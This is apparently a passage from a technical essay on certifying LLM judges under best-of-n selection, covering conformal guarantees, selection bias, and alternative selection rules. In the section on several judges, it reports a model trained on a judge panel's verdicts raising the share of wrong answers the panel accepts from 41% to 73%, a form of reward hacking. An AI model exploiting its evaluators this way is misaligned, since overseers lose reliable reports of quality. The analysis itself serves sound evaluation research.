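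GPT-4 without abstention never reached 90% agreement. The safety margin in the upper bound also mattered. When the researchers set GPT-4's threshold without it, so that the observed disagreement rate was just below 10%, agreement on the test cases reached 90% in only 47.5% of the splits.

How often a judge abstains depends on how well its confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues showed the judge a few of one annotator's past choices and asked it to predict that person's verdict. They repeated this for five annotators and averaged the probabilities to estimate the judge's confidence.

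Some abstention is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum for a model that is wrong on a share μ of all cases when the target error rate α is lower than μ. Even if it abstains only on cases it would get wrong, it has to abstain on at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 79% of the TL;DR pairs, so a 90% target forces it to abstain on at least 12%.

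### What the 2026 certificates assume

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less demanding rule for pairwise judges. It accepts a threshold if the number of disagreements among the calibration cases that pass it is at most α times the number of those cases, minus 1. With 100 passing cases and an α of 10%, this allows nine disagreements, while the binomial bound with a δ of 10% allows five.

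The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, with one error level instead of two. Disagreement is at most α on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the threshold from a particular set may allow more. In the tests with a 10% target, disagreement averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%, so it probably exceeded 10% in many individual splits.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to hold any rank, so with 99 calibration cases it has a 1% chance of getting the highest score of the 100. Jung and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently from one source, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. Badshah and colleagues warn that changes in the prompts, or strategic behaviour by the models being evaluated, may weaken their guarantee.

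A certificate for individual comparisons doesn't automatically cover the winner of several. In a knockout among 16 answers, the best answer must win four rounds. If the judge errs 10% of the time in each round, the chance of losing the best answer could be as high as 40%. The later rounds also compare answers that have already won, while the calibration set contains ordinary pairs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to best-of-n in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. Each case is a prompt with m candidate outputs and a human's favourite among them. The calibration set determines how long a shortlist must be to contain the favourite with, say, 90% probability. The judge then picks one output from the shortlist or abstains, using a threshold calculated much as in Jung and colleagues' method. If both stages have an error level of 10%, the target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%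 agreement. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the favourite more often when the judge is confident.

Here the exchangeable cases are prompts, and choosing among the candidates is part of each case, so the choice doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The candidates still have to come from the same models in the same number. Agreement means only that the judge chose the person's favourite, and all the candidates may be bad.

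In tests with ten candidates, this method met the 81% target in 90–97% of random splits, while certificates without the shortlist met it in only 48–79%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rate to confidence becoming a less reliable sign of fewer errors when there are many candidates. That explanation is doubtful because, as Kotte also notes, stopping at the first failed threshold preserves the guarantee whether or not errors rise steadily as confidence falls. An uneven rise in errors should reduce coverage instead.

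Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. Without the shortlist, agreement for one judge on one dataset averaged 86% across splits, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, yet agreement reportedly fell below 81% in about 21% of the splits. For any distribution with that average and standard deviation, that share could be at most about 8%. The advantage of the shortlist is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

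### From random outputs to winners

The same calculations work for a judge that accepts or rejects single outputs. Suppose a developer labels one random output for each of several hundred prompts, certifies that the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time, and then uses the judge for best-of-16 selection.

The certified 90% is an average over outputs from the calibration set's source. It does not guarantee any level of agreement within a particular group of those outputs. For example, the average is 90% if agreement is 99% on nine outputs in ten and 9% on the rest.

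Best-of-16 selection keeps only the output the judge scores highest. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration outputs and 16 new ones, all independent draws from one source. An output picked at random from the 16 has a 1% chance of outscoring all 99. The highest-scoring of the 16 has a 16/115 chance, or about 14%. The winner is therefore not exchangeable with the calibration outputs, even though each of the 16 was before the judge compared their scores.

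This matters because the judge's error rate varies with both the score and the prompt, as in the earlier examples. Selection changes how often each combination of score and prompt occurs, which changes the average error rate. Restricting the certificate to confident verdicts narrows the range of scores, but the certificate still gives only an average over that range.

The certificate still holds for random outputs, but agreement on winners may be higher or lower. Without further assumptions, only the earlier worst-case bound, 1 − (1 − e)^n, applies to winners. With an error rate e of 10% and n = 16, the judge could be wrong about as many as 81% of them.

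Certificates can still hold after some changes in the source of the answers. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chat models and tested them on answers from a different group. Agreement reached the 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is useful evidence for developers who evaluate new models, but the test didn't select pairs based on high scores from the judge.

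Other changes do break certificates. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. In 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the error rate among accepted outputs was also above it.

### Drug candidates and house prices

Statisticians have measured how selection affects guarantees of this kind in other fields. A common form is the prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability. For a chemical compound, the set might be "active", "inactive" or both. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of real drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, in which the sets were supposed to miss the true outcome 1% of the time. Among the promising compounds, whose sets contained only "active", more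 than 30% were wrong.

Both rates can be true at once, as in this invented example. Suppose 200 of 10,000 compounds are active, every set contains a single outcome, and 100 sets are wrong. Of the wrong sets, 90 label an inactive compound "active" and 10 label an active compound "inactive". Then 280 compounds are labelled "active", and 90 of them (32%) are inactive, even though only 1% of all sets are wrong.

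Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, report a similar failure with house prices. Their prediction intervals should have contained the true price 90% of the time, but did so only 61.51% of the time for the houses their selection rule picked. When they applied the same rule to the calibration set and recalculated the intervals from the calibration houses it picked, coverage rose to 91.43%.

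Neither case involved an AI judge or best-of-n, so the figures don't predict how far agreement will fall for a judge. But they show that a correct guarantee can fail badly on selected cases in real data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain the usual mechanism in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If a model's errors are larger where its predictions are high, an interval with the right average width is too narrow for cases selected because their predictions exceed a cutoff.

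### Which calibrated scores survive

A well-calibrated score avoids the problem if the calibration holds within each prompt, but may not if it holds only over all prompts together. For example, if 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are right for each prompt, then a winner with a score of 0.9 should also have a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose first that it holds within each prompt: for every prompt and every score s, a share s of the outputs with that score are right. Let Y(i) be 1 if output i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The n outputs are independent draws for the same prompt, so given output i's own score, the other scores add no information about Y(i). Therefore

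P(Y(i) = 1 | prompt, all n scores) = S(i).

Best-of-n chooses i* from the scores alone, with a random draw in case of a tie. The choice therefore adds no information about the labels beyond what the scores already contain, and

P(Y(i*) = 1 | prompt, all n scores) = S(i*).

Averaging over all batches whose winner scores s shows that a share s of those winners are right. This holds for every prompt, so it holds for any mix of prompts. The proof works for any n and any selection rule that uses only the scores. It generalises the earlier result that correctly shrunk scores don't overstate the quality of selected outputs.

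The agreement rate can still fall after selection. Suppose that on some prompt 90% of outputs score 0.05 and 10% score 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the judge accepts anything above 0.5. The judge agrees with the reference labels on 91.5% of random outputs. Under best-of-16, the winner scores 0.6 about 81% of the time, and agreement falls to 66%. However, a developer can see this risk in the score, because a winner that scores 0.6 has a 60% chance of being right. A developer who used only winners with scores of at least 0.9 would be right at least 90% of the time.

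The proof also assumes that the outputs are independent. If a developer asks a model for four different answers to a question with one correct answer, at most one of them can be right. When two of the four score 0.9, each one's score is evidence against the other, so the winner's chance of being right is less than 0.9 on average.

Now suppose the calibration holds only over all prompts together. Half of the prompts are easy, and every output to them is right. The judge scores 90% of these outputs 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The other prompts are hard, and every output to them is wrong. The judge scores 10% of these outputs 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Over all random outputs, exactly 90% of those scored 0.9 and exactly 10% of those scored 0.1 are right, so no calibration check on pooled random outputs could find a fault with this judge.

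Under best-of-16, almost every easy prompt has a winner that scores 0.9. A hard prompt also has one unless all 16 outputs score 0.1, which happens with probability 0.9^16, or 19%. So 81% of hard prompts produce a winner that scores 0.9, and all of these winners are wrong. The table shows the results for several values of n when the judge accepts only outputs that score 0.9.

| n | Winners that score 0.9 | Share of these that are right | Agreement on all winners |
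|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 59% | 84% | 90% |
| 4 | 67% | 74% | 83% |
| 16 | 91% | 55% | 59% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

With 500 random labelled outputs, one per prompt, and a δ of 10%, a developer could typically certify about 88% agreement. The certificate would be correct, but agreement on the best-of-16 winners would be 59%. A confidence threshold wouldn't help, because the judge is equally confident in all its verdicts. Measuring agreement at n = 2 wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the rate there is still 90% by coincidence.

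The example is extreme, since real prompts rarely have outputs that are all correct or all wrong. But developers can usually check only pooled calibration, because checking it within each prompt would take many labelled outputs per prompt at every score.

### Labelling the winners

The most direct fix is to certify the outputs that users will see. The developer collects fresh calibration prompts from the source the system will serve, runs the full selection procedure on each, and has people label only the winner. If the calibration prompts and future prompts are exchangeable, so are their winners, because the same procedure produces them all. The binomial bound then applies to the winners without any assumption about the judge's scores or how they vary between prompts.

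Suppose the developer labels 300 winners and finds no disagreement with the judge. If the true disagreement rate were R, the chance of this would be (1 − R)^300. Setting this to 5% gives R = 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the judge disagrees with people on no more than about 1% of winners. With 15 disagreements, an observed rate of 5%, the bound would be 7.6%. Certifying just 90% agreement would take 29 winners with no disagreements.

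The judge can also abstain when its confidence in the winner falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer applies Jung and colleagues' procedure to the labelled winners, starting with a strict value and loosening it step by step. In the example with easy and hard prompts, the developer would find that no threshold certifies 90% agreement among the accepted winners at n = 16, because only 55% of them are right.

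To get 300 winners at n = 16, the model has to write 4,800 outputs and the judge has to score them all, but people label only the winners. Human labels usually cost more than samples, so this often costs no more than labelling 300 random outputs. But the developer can't simply reuse old labels of random outputs, and the winners may be harder to label because the judge's mistakes among them are often convincing.

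The certificate applies only to the n, model, judge and prompt source that the developer tested. If any of these changes, including the judge's instructions, the developer needs new winners and new labels. The certificate can also become invalid without any change to the system if users' prompts become harder over time.

The certificate also covers only an average over prompts. Agreement could be 95% across all winners but much lower on medical questions, if these are a small share of the prompts. A developer who needs a guarantee for medical questions has to label enough winners from those questions.

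Comparing several systems on the same labels creates another winner's curse. If a developer tests five values of n on the same prompts and reports the bound only for the one with the fewest disagreements, that bound is too optimistic. Dividing the 5% risk among the five tests restores the guarantee. With no disagreements among 300 winners, the bound then rises from 1.0% to 1.5%.

The sample size is the number of prompts, not the number of outputs. Drawing ten batches of 16 outputs for each of 30 prompts also gives 300 winners, but they are not 300 independent cases. If the judge is wrong on a type of hard prompt that makes up 5% of the source, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 prompts is of that type, so all 300 winners may look fine.

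### Reference sets

Jin and Ren offer a repair that leaves the calibration set as it is and uses only the part of it that resembles the selected case. The aim is selection-conditional coverage:

P(the prediction set contains the true outcome | the case was selected) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary guarantee does not condition on the case having been selected. For a selected case, the method swaps in each labelled calibration case, one at a time, and reruns the selection. If the calibration case is also selected in that position, the method adds it to the reference set. It then calculates the prediction set from the reference set alone.

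This works because, given that the case in this position won, the selected case and each member of the reference set were equally likely to be in that position. Exchangeability therefore holds again within this smaller group.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a simpler version for symmetric selection rules, which treat calibration cases and the new case alike. One example is a rule that selects everything above a fixed cutoff. Best-of-n isn't symmetric, because it compares the new outputs with each other but not with the calibration outputs. The swaps account for this difference.

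No reruns are necessary when the rule selects the highest score. The reference set is every calibration output that scores higher than the runner-up. If the winner scores 0.95 and the runner-up scores 0.91, the set contains every calibration output scoring above 0.91.

The drawback is that most of the labels go unused. When all outputs come from one source and no scores tie, on average 2/(n + 1) of the calibration outputs beat the runner-up. With 500 labelled outputs, that is about 59 at n = 16 and 15 at n = 64. In its basic form, the method needs at least 9 reference cases to exclude any outcome at 90% confidence, and at least 19 at 95%. At n = 64, the prediction set for a winner will therefore often be valid but useless at 95% confidence, because it will contain both "right" and "wrong".

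Ordinary best-of-n faces a more serious obstacle. The theorem requires the calibration cases and the selected case to be exchangeable given the other new cases. In best-of-n, the other new cases are answers to the same prompt, so their scores can indicate that the prompt is hard. That difficulty affects the selected answer but not calibration outputs from other prompts.

In the example with easy and hard prompts, the reference set for a winner that scores 0.9 consists almost entirely of calibration outputs with the same score. About 90% of those outputs are right, but only 55% of the winners with that score are. To meet the theorem's condition, the developer would need many labelled outputs for the prompt the system is trying to answer, and could then simply use one that people had labelled as right.

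The method suits selection across prompts much better. Suppose a developer has one output for each of 10,000 prompts and keeps the 500 with the highest scores as training data. The condition is reasonable here because each output comes from its own prompt. With 500 labelled outputs from the same source, the reference set would contain about 25 of them.

A developer can combine both repairs, for example when running best-of-16 on every prompt and then showing users only the highest-scoring winners. Labelled winners from fresh prompts correct for the selection within each prompt, and the reference set corrects for the selection among the winners.

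A developer who already has labelled random outputs can sometimes reweight them instead. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, consider new cases that differ from the calibration cases only in how often certain known features occur. They weight each calibration case by how common its features are among the new cases relative to the calibration cases.

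For best-of-n without ties, this weight is n·u^(n−1), where u is the output's score quantile among outputs for the same prompt. To estimate u, the developer samples and scores more outputs for every calibration prompt, which need no labels. In the easy-and-hard example, the corresponding weights for tied scores give the correct agreement rate of 59%.

Reweighting saves labels only when n is small. The few calibration outputs that rank near the top for their prompts receive most of the weight, so 500 labels are equivalent to about 61 labelled winners at n = 16 and 16 at n = 64. Errors in the estimated quantiles also matter more as n grows, because the weight becomes more sensitive to small changes in u near the top.

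## Selection rules that limit the judge's errors

Labelling winners shows a developer how often the judge is wrong about the outputs that users see, but it doesn't improve those outputs. To improve them, the developer has to change the selection rule or the judge.

Correcting the judge's scores doesn't necessarily improve the selection. In the normal model with equal variances for quality and noise, a developer using best-of-16 could subtract 1.25 from every score, or halve every score, and the top score would be right on average. But best-of-16 would still return the same output, because neither correction changes the order of the scores. Gui and colleagues point out that the same is true of any correction that preserves the order.

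A corrected score is still useful for later decisions, such as whether to show the output. Halving the score works better here than subtracting a fixed amount because the overstatement grows with the score. An output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, but subtracting 1.25 gives 2.75.

### Capping n

The simplest change is to draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts to set limits on n, the number of samples. If the top-scoring eighth of answers to those prompts were worse than average, they chose the n that had worked best on them. Otherwise they kept n = 32.

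On the other half, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across the 65 combinations of judge and task (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.68), and by 9.2 points in the six combinations with bad top scores. Those six account for the entire average gain (6 × 9.2 / 65 ≈ 0.85), so the caps gained nothing overall in the other 59. In three of the six, accuracy fell as soon as n exceeded 1, so the best cap was n = 1, which leaves the judge unused.

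Setting a cap requires several labelled answers to each test prompt. A single cap is also a compromise between prompts, because a low one would have improved results on the problems where Yano and colleagues found overoptimization and worsened them on the others.

Capping the number of samples, n, also limits the worst case. By the earlier bound, a judge with 95% agreement on random outputs misjudges at most 19% of selected outputs when n = 4 and at most 56% when n = 16.

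### Softer selection

A developer can also keep a large n but give the top score less influence. Soft best-of-n picks output i at random with a probability proportional to

e^(λ·S(i)).

At λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With the scores from the first best-of-4 example and λ = 10, soft selection returns the judge's top-scoring answer (the third) 55% of the time and the best answer (the second) 33% of the time. The average quality is 0.76, compared with 0.70 for best-of-4. When the judge's top choice is the best answer, soft selection lowers average quality.

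Soft selection uses the values of the scores as well as their order. Halving all the scores has the same effect as halving λ, so shrinking them equally does change the choice. Gui and colleagues avoided this with a soft rule based on ranks. It gained 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, as the caps did, but only 0.68 points on average over all 65. It must have lost about 0.2 points on average in the other 59, probably because it softens the choice even when the judge is good.

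Sriraman and Block propose drawing N outputs and returning one at random from the N/M that the judge scores highest (the top quarter if M = 4). The rule finds this top group separately for each prompt, which a single acceptance cutoff for all prompts can't do. However large N is, no output becomes more than M times as likely as in a single draw. The judge therefore misjudges at most M·e of the selected outputs, where e is its error rate on random ones. With 95% agreement on random outputs and M = 4, that limit is 20%.

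The table applies this rule to two earlier examples: the judge whose top 1% of scores go mostly to wrong answers, and the normal model.

| Rule | Right answers with the faulty top 1% | Average quality in the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 56.4% | 0.90 |
| Best-of-100 | 28.3% | 1.77 |
| Random pick from the top 25 of 100 | 58.0% | 0.89 |

The random pick beats best-of-n at every n when the judge is faulty, but it needs 100 samples to match best-of-6 when the judge is sound. The developer also has to tune M, much as they would tune n. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice for developers who don't mind a decline at large n.

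### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose making n itself random. In their method, Best-of-Poisson, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging the weight n·u^(n−1) over the possible values of n gives quantile u the weight

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)).

The appeal of soft selection and Best-of-Poisson is mostly theoretical. Exponential weights like those of soft selection reach a given average score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original distribution of outputs. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of that minimum when scores are quantiles, and it has only one setting to choose.

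But a rule can raise the score efficiently and still be no safer. With the faulty judge above, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 16 samples returns a right answer 52.6% of the time, the same as best-of-16. Khalaf and colleagues also found that true quality under Best-of-Poisson rises and then falls as μ grows.

Their second method, HedgeTune, looks for the best setting. It takes a set of outputs with both scores and reference labels, converts the scores to quantiles, and finds where average true quality stops rising. For best-of-n, this is the n at which

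∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is again the average true quality at quantile u. The factor that multiplies Q(u) is the rate at which quantile u gains weight as n grows. At n = 16, quantiles above about 0.94 gain weight and those below lose it. The best n is the point where the quality gained at the top equals the quality lost below. For the faulty judge the solution is n = 5.9, which agrees with the peak at n = 6 in the earlier table. For soft selection, the corresponding condition is that score quantile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected outputs.

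HedgeTune needs labels only once, to find the setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger AI judge, but HedgeTune can't correct errors that the two judges share. The method also assumes that true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the setting changes. It can switch more often, so the search may settle on a low point or a peak that isn't the highest. Plotting true quality across the full range of settings, using the same labels, would reveal this.

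In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the scores equal to true quality except in the top 5%, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% higher quality than best-of-n. They chose λ knowing the true quality, so a developer with fewer labels should expect a smaller gain. In their tests with small trained judges, a well-chosen λ kept quality near its peak where best-of-n declined. When a judge was wrong throughout, the best λ was 0, which selects an answer at random.

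### Pessimistic selection

Exponential weights can still strongly favour extreme scores. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, an output that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5. Huang and colleagues use a more cautious rule, which *Best-of-Tails* describes as weighting outputs in proportion to their scores. The output that scores 1 is then only twice as likely to be chosen. Huang and colleagues prove that quality under their rule doesn't decline as the number of samples grows. On GSM8K with the OASST judge, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but levelled off under their rule.

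Because the rule is cautious, it may miss good outputs. Yu and colleagues note that it has difficulty beating best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block also prove that its win rate can fall short of the ideal by many times as much as that of a random pick from the top N/M. Adam Block co-wrote all three papers, so these criticisms come partly from one of the rule's designers.

*Best-of-Tails* tries to get the benefits of both kinds of weights by adjusting between them for each prompt. It estimates how tightly the top √N scores cluster near the maximum, and the more tightly they cluster, the closer its weights come to those of the cautious rule. On GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with N up to 1,024, it was more accurate than the cautious rule and avoided best-of-n's decline in accuracy.

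The method needs no labels when it selects, but the shape of the scores can't show whether the top answers are right. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores was a poor warning sign. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and at N = 16 it would be based on four scores.

Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers, in a method they call caution. A learned judge turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. They trained a small second network to predict those numbers from ordinary answers by the writing model. The network predicts well for answers like the ones it learned from and badly for unusual ones, so the size of its error can serve as a penalty:

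adjusted score = S − λ·(prediction error).

Best-of-n then uses the adjusted scores. Each cell in the table shows the peak accuracy followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Judge alone | Judge with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

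On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the other two tasks, the best results came from ignoring the judge and picking the most typical answer, which is as much evidence that this judge was poor as that the penalty works.

Some of the gain may also come from ranking badly formatted answers lower. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, and the authors think this was probably because the answer lacked the required format. A simple program that checks the format could remove such answers with less computation.

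Larger prediction networks roughly halved the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy at n = 512, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well. Training the network requires only prompts and sampled answers, though choosing λ requires some labels. The penalty takes about as much computing as the judge's scoring and requires access to the judge's internal numbers, which commercial services rarely provide. It may also lower the score of an exceptionally good answer because that answer is unusual.

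### Several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the errors that each makes independently. If m judges each have noise with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the noise in the average score has variance

v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Adding judges reduces the independent part of their error but not the part they share. In the normal model with 16 sampled outputs (n = 16) and a judge error variance of 1 (v = 1), a single judge selects outputs with an average quality of 1.25. Four judges with independent errors raise this to 1.58. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four judges reach only 1.39, and adding more judges cannot raise the average above 1.44.

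*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. By the same formula, they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Best-of-n makes these shared errors more common among the outputs users see, because an output that every judge overrates tends to have the highest average score.

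Zhou tested a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. The answers came from the model that Zhou had trained on its own verdicts. In the mildest of three runs, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two reduced the errors very little. Across all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

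Shared errors explain only part of this result, because each judge was also lenient on its own. The three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so even if their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of them. Training the model against the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%.

A similar panel did better on programs from a model without this training. It accepted 16% of wrong programs, compared with 26% for its strictest member. The panel's rate is still 2.4 times the rate for independent judges. The panel must also have rejected at least 13% of correct programs, because one of its members did.

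Zhou attributes the shared errors to plausibility. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5%. Instead, all three accept 36.5%. Replacing unanimity with a majority vote doesn't help, because the most plausible wrong answers still pass. A panel should gain more from a member that uses different evidence, such as the result of running the code.

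### Making the judge answer first

Zhou had more success by having the judge first solve the problem itself, then accept the model's answer only if the two answers match. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge makes the same mistake. As long as the judge reaches its answer independently, its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate in solving the problems.

On the arithmetic problems, a Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. It could still see the model's answer, so the improvement didn't depend on hiding it.

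This setting suited the method unusually well. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model that wrote the answers solved about 20%. Since an accepted answer always matches the judge's own, a developer who only needs the final number could return the judge's answer directly. The method is more useful when the output contains more than a final number, such as a full explanation or a program.

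In the best-of-16 test on programs, answering first reduced the gap between approval and true quality from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters (95% confidence interval for the reduction 0.064 to 0.237). It increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A judge with 14 billion parameters had a gap of 0.225, no better than the 8-billion-parameter judge. Correct programs can differ from one another, so the judge can't require an exact match, and the limit on its false-positive rate no longer applies.

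The method runs without labels, but a developer needs some to find out whether the judge can solve the tasks. It also uses much more compute, since Zhou allowed up to 24,576 tokens for each of the judge's solutions. If the judge solves the problem without seeing the outputs, the same solution can be used for all n outputs.

### Limiting what the judge can overrule

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, leave the judge unchanged but restrict when its choice counts. Their system starts with the most common of four answers. For questions that come with documents, it switches to the judge's preferred answer only if that answer appears word for word in the documents and the most common one doesn't. If neither appears, the system makes another model call to get a new answer, which it uses only if that answer appears in the documents. In all other cases, it keeps the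 most common answer.

The judge can therefore replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only if the wrong answer appears in the documents and the correct one doesn't. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and on GSM8K.

| Selection rule | HotpotQA, 30 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | GSM8K, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.3% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
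| Most common answer | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge's choice | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Evidence rule | 26.7% | 17.3% | 58.2% |

The final test used 30 questions that had played no part in developing the rule. The system kept the most common answer 22 times, switched to the judge's choice four times and used a new answer four times. None of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. But the evidence rule got only eight questions right, compared with six for the most common answer, and that difference could easily be chance. The judge's poor result was probably bad luck too, since on 300 questions it did about as well as the most common answer.

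On those 300 questions, the evidence rule got six more right than choosing the most common answer did (p = 0.03), which modestly supports the idea. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence. Those problems come without documents, and the system returns an answer that a model call derives and checks itself, so the improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than from restricting the judge.

The rule selects answers without labels, but it needs documents that contain the answer. It rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the documents, and it can accept a wrong name that appears in them. The judge and the additional model call together took about 5 seconds per HotpotQA question. For code, unit tests can serve the same purpose as the documents, as they did in Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

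### Labels and certificates

Most of these methods can run without labels, but a developer needs some to choose their settings or to check that they help.

| Method | What the labels are for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Finding the best n | Lost improvement on prompts where more samples help |
| Soft selection, Best-of-Poisson, random pick from the top N/M | Choosing the setting, for example with HedgeTune | Less improvement when the judge is good |
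| *Best-of-Tails* | Checking its settings | At least 50 samples per prompt |
| Penalty for unusual answers | Choosing its strength | A second network and access to the judge's internals |
| Panel of judges | Measuring shared errors | Several judge calls per output |
| Judge that answers first | Checking that it can solve the tasks | A full solution by the judge |
| Evidence rule | Checking that it helps | Documents and a further model call |

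None of these methods certifies agreement by itself. The cap and the random pick from the top N/M come closest, because they limit how far agreement can fall below a rate certified on random outputs. But the limits are loose. If agreement is certified at 95% on random outputs, it is guaranteed to be only about 80% after best-of-4 or a random pick from the top quarter.

For a tighter guarantee, the developer has to label winners that the new rule selects, on prompts that were not used to choose the rule or its settings.
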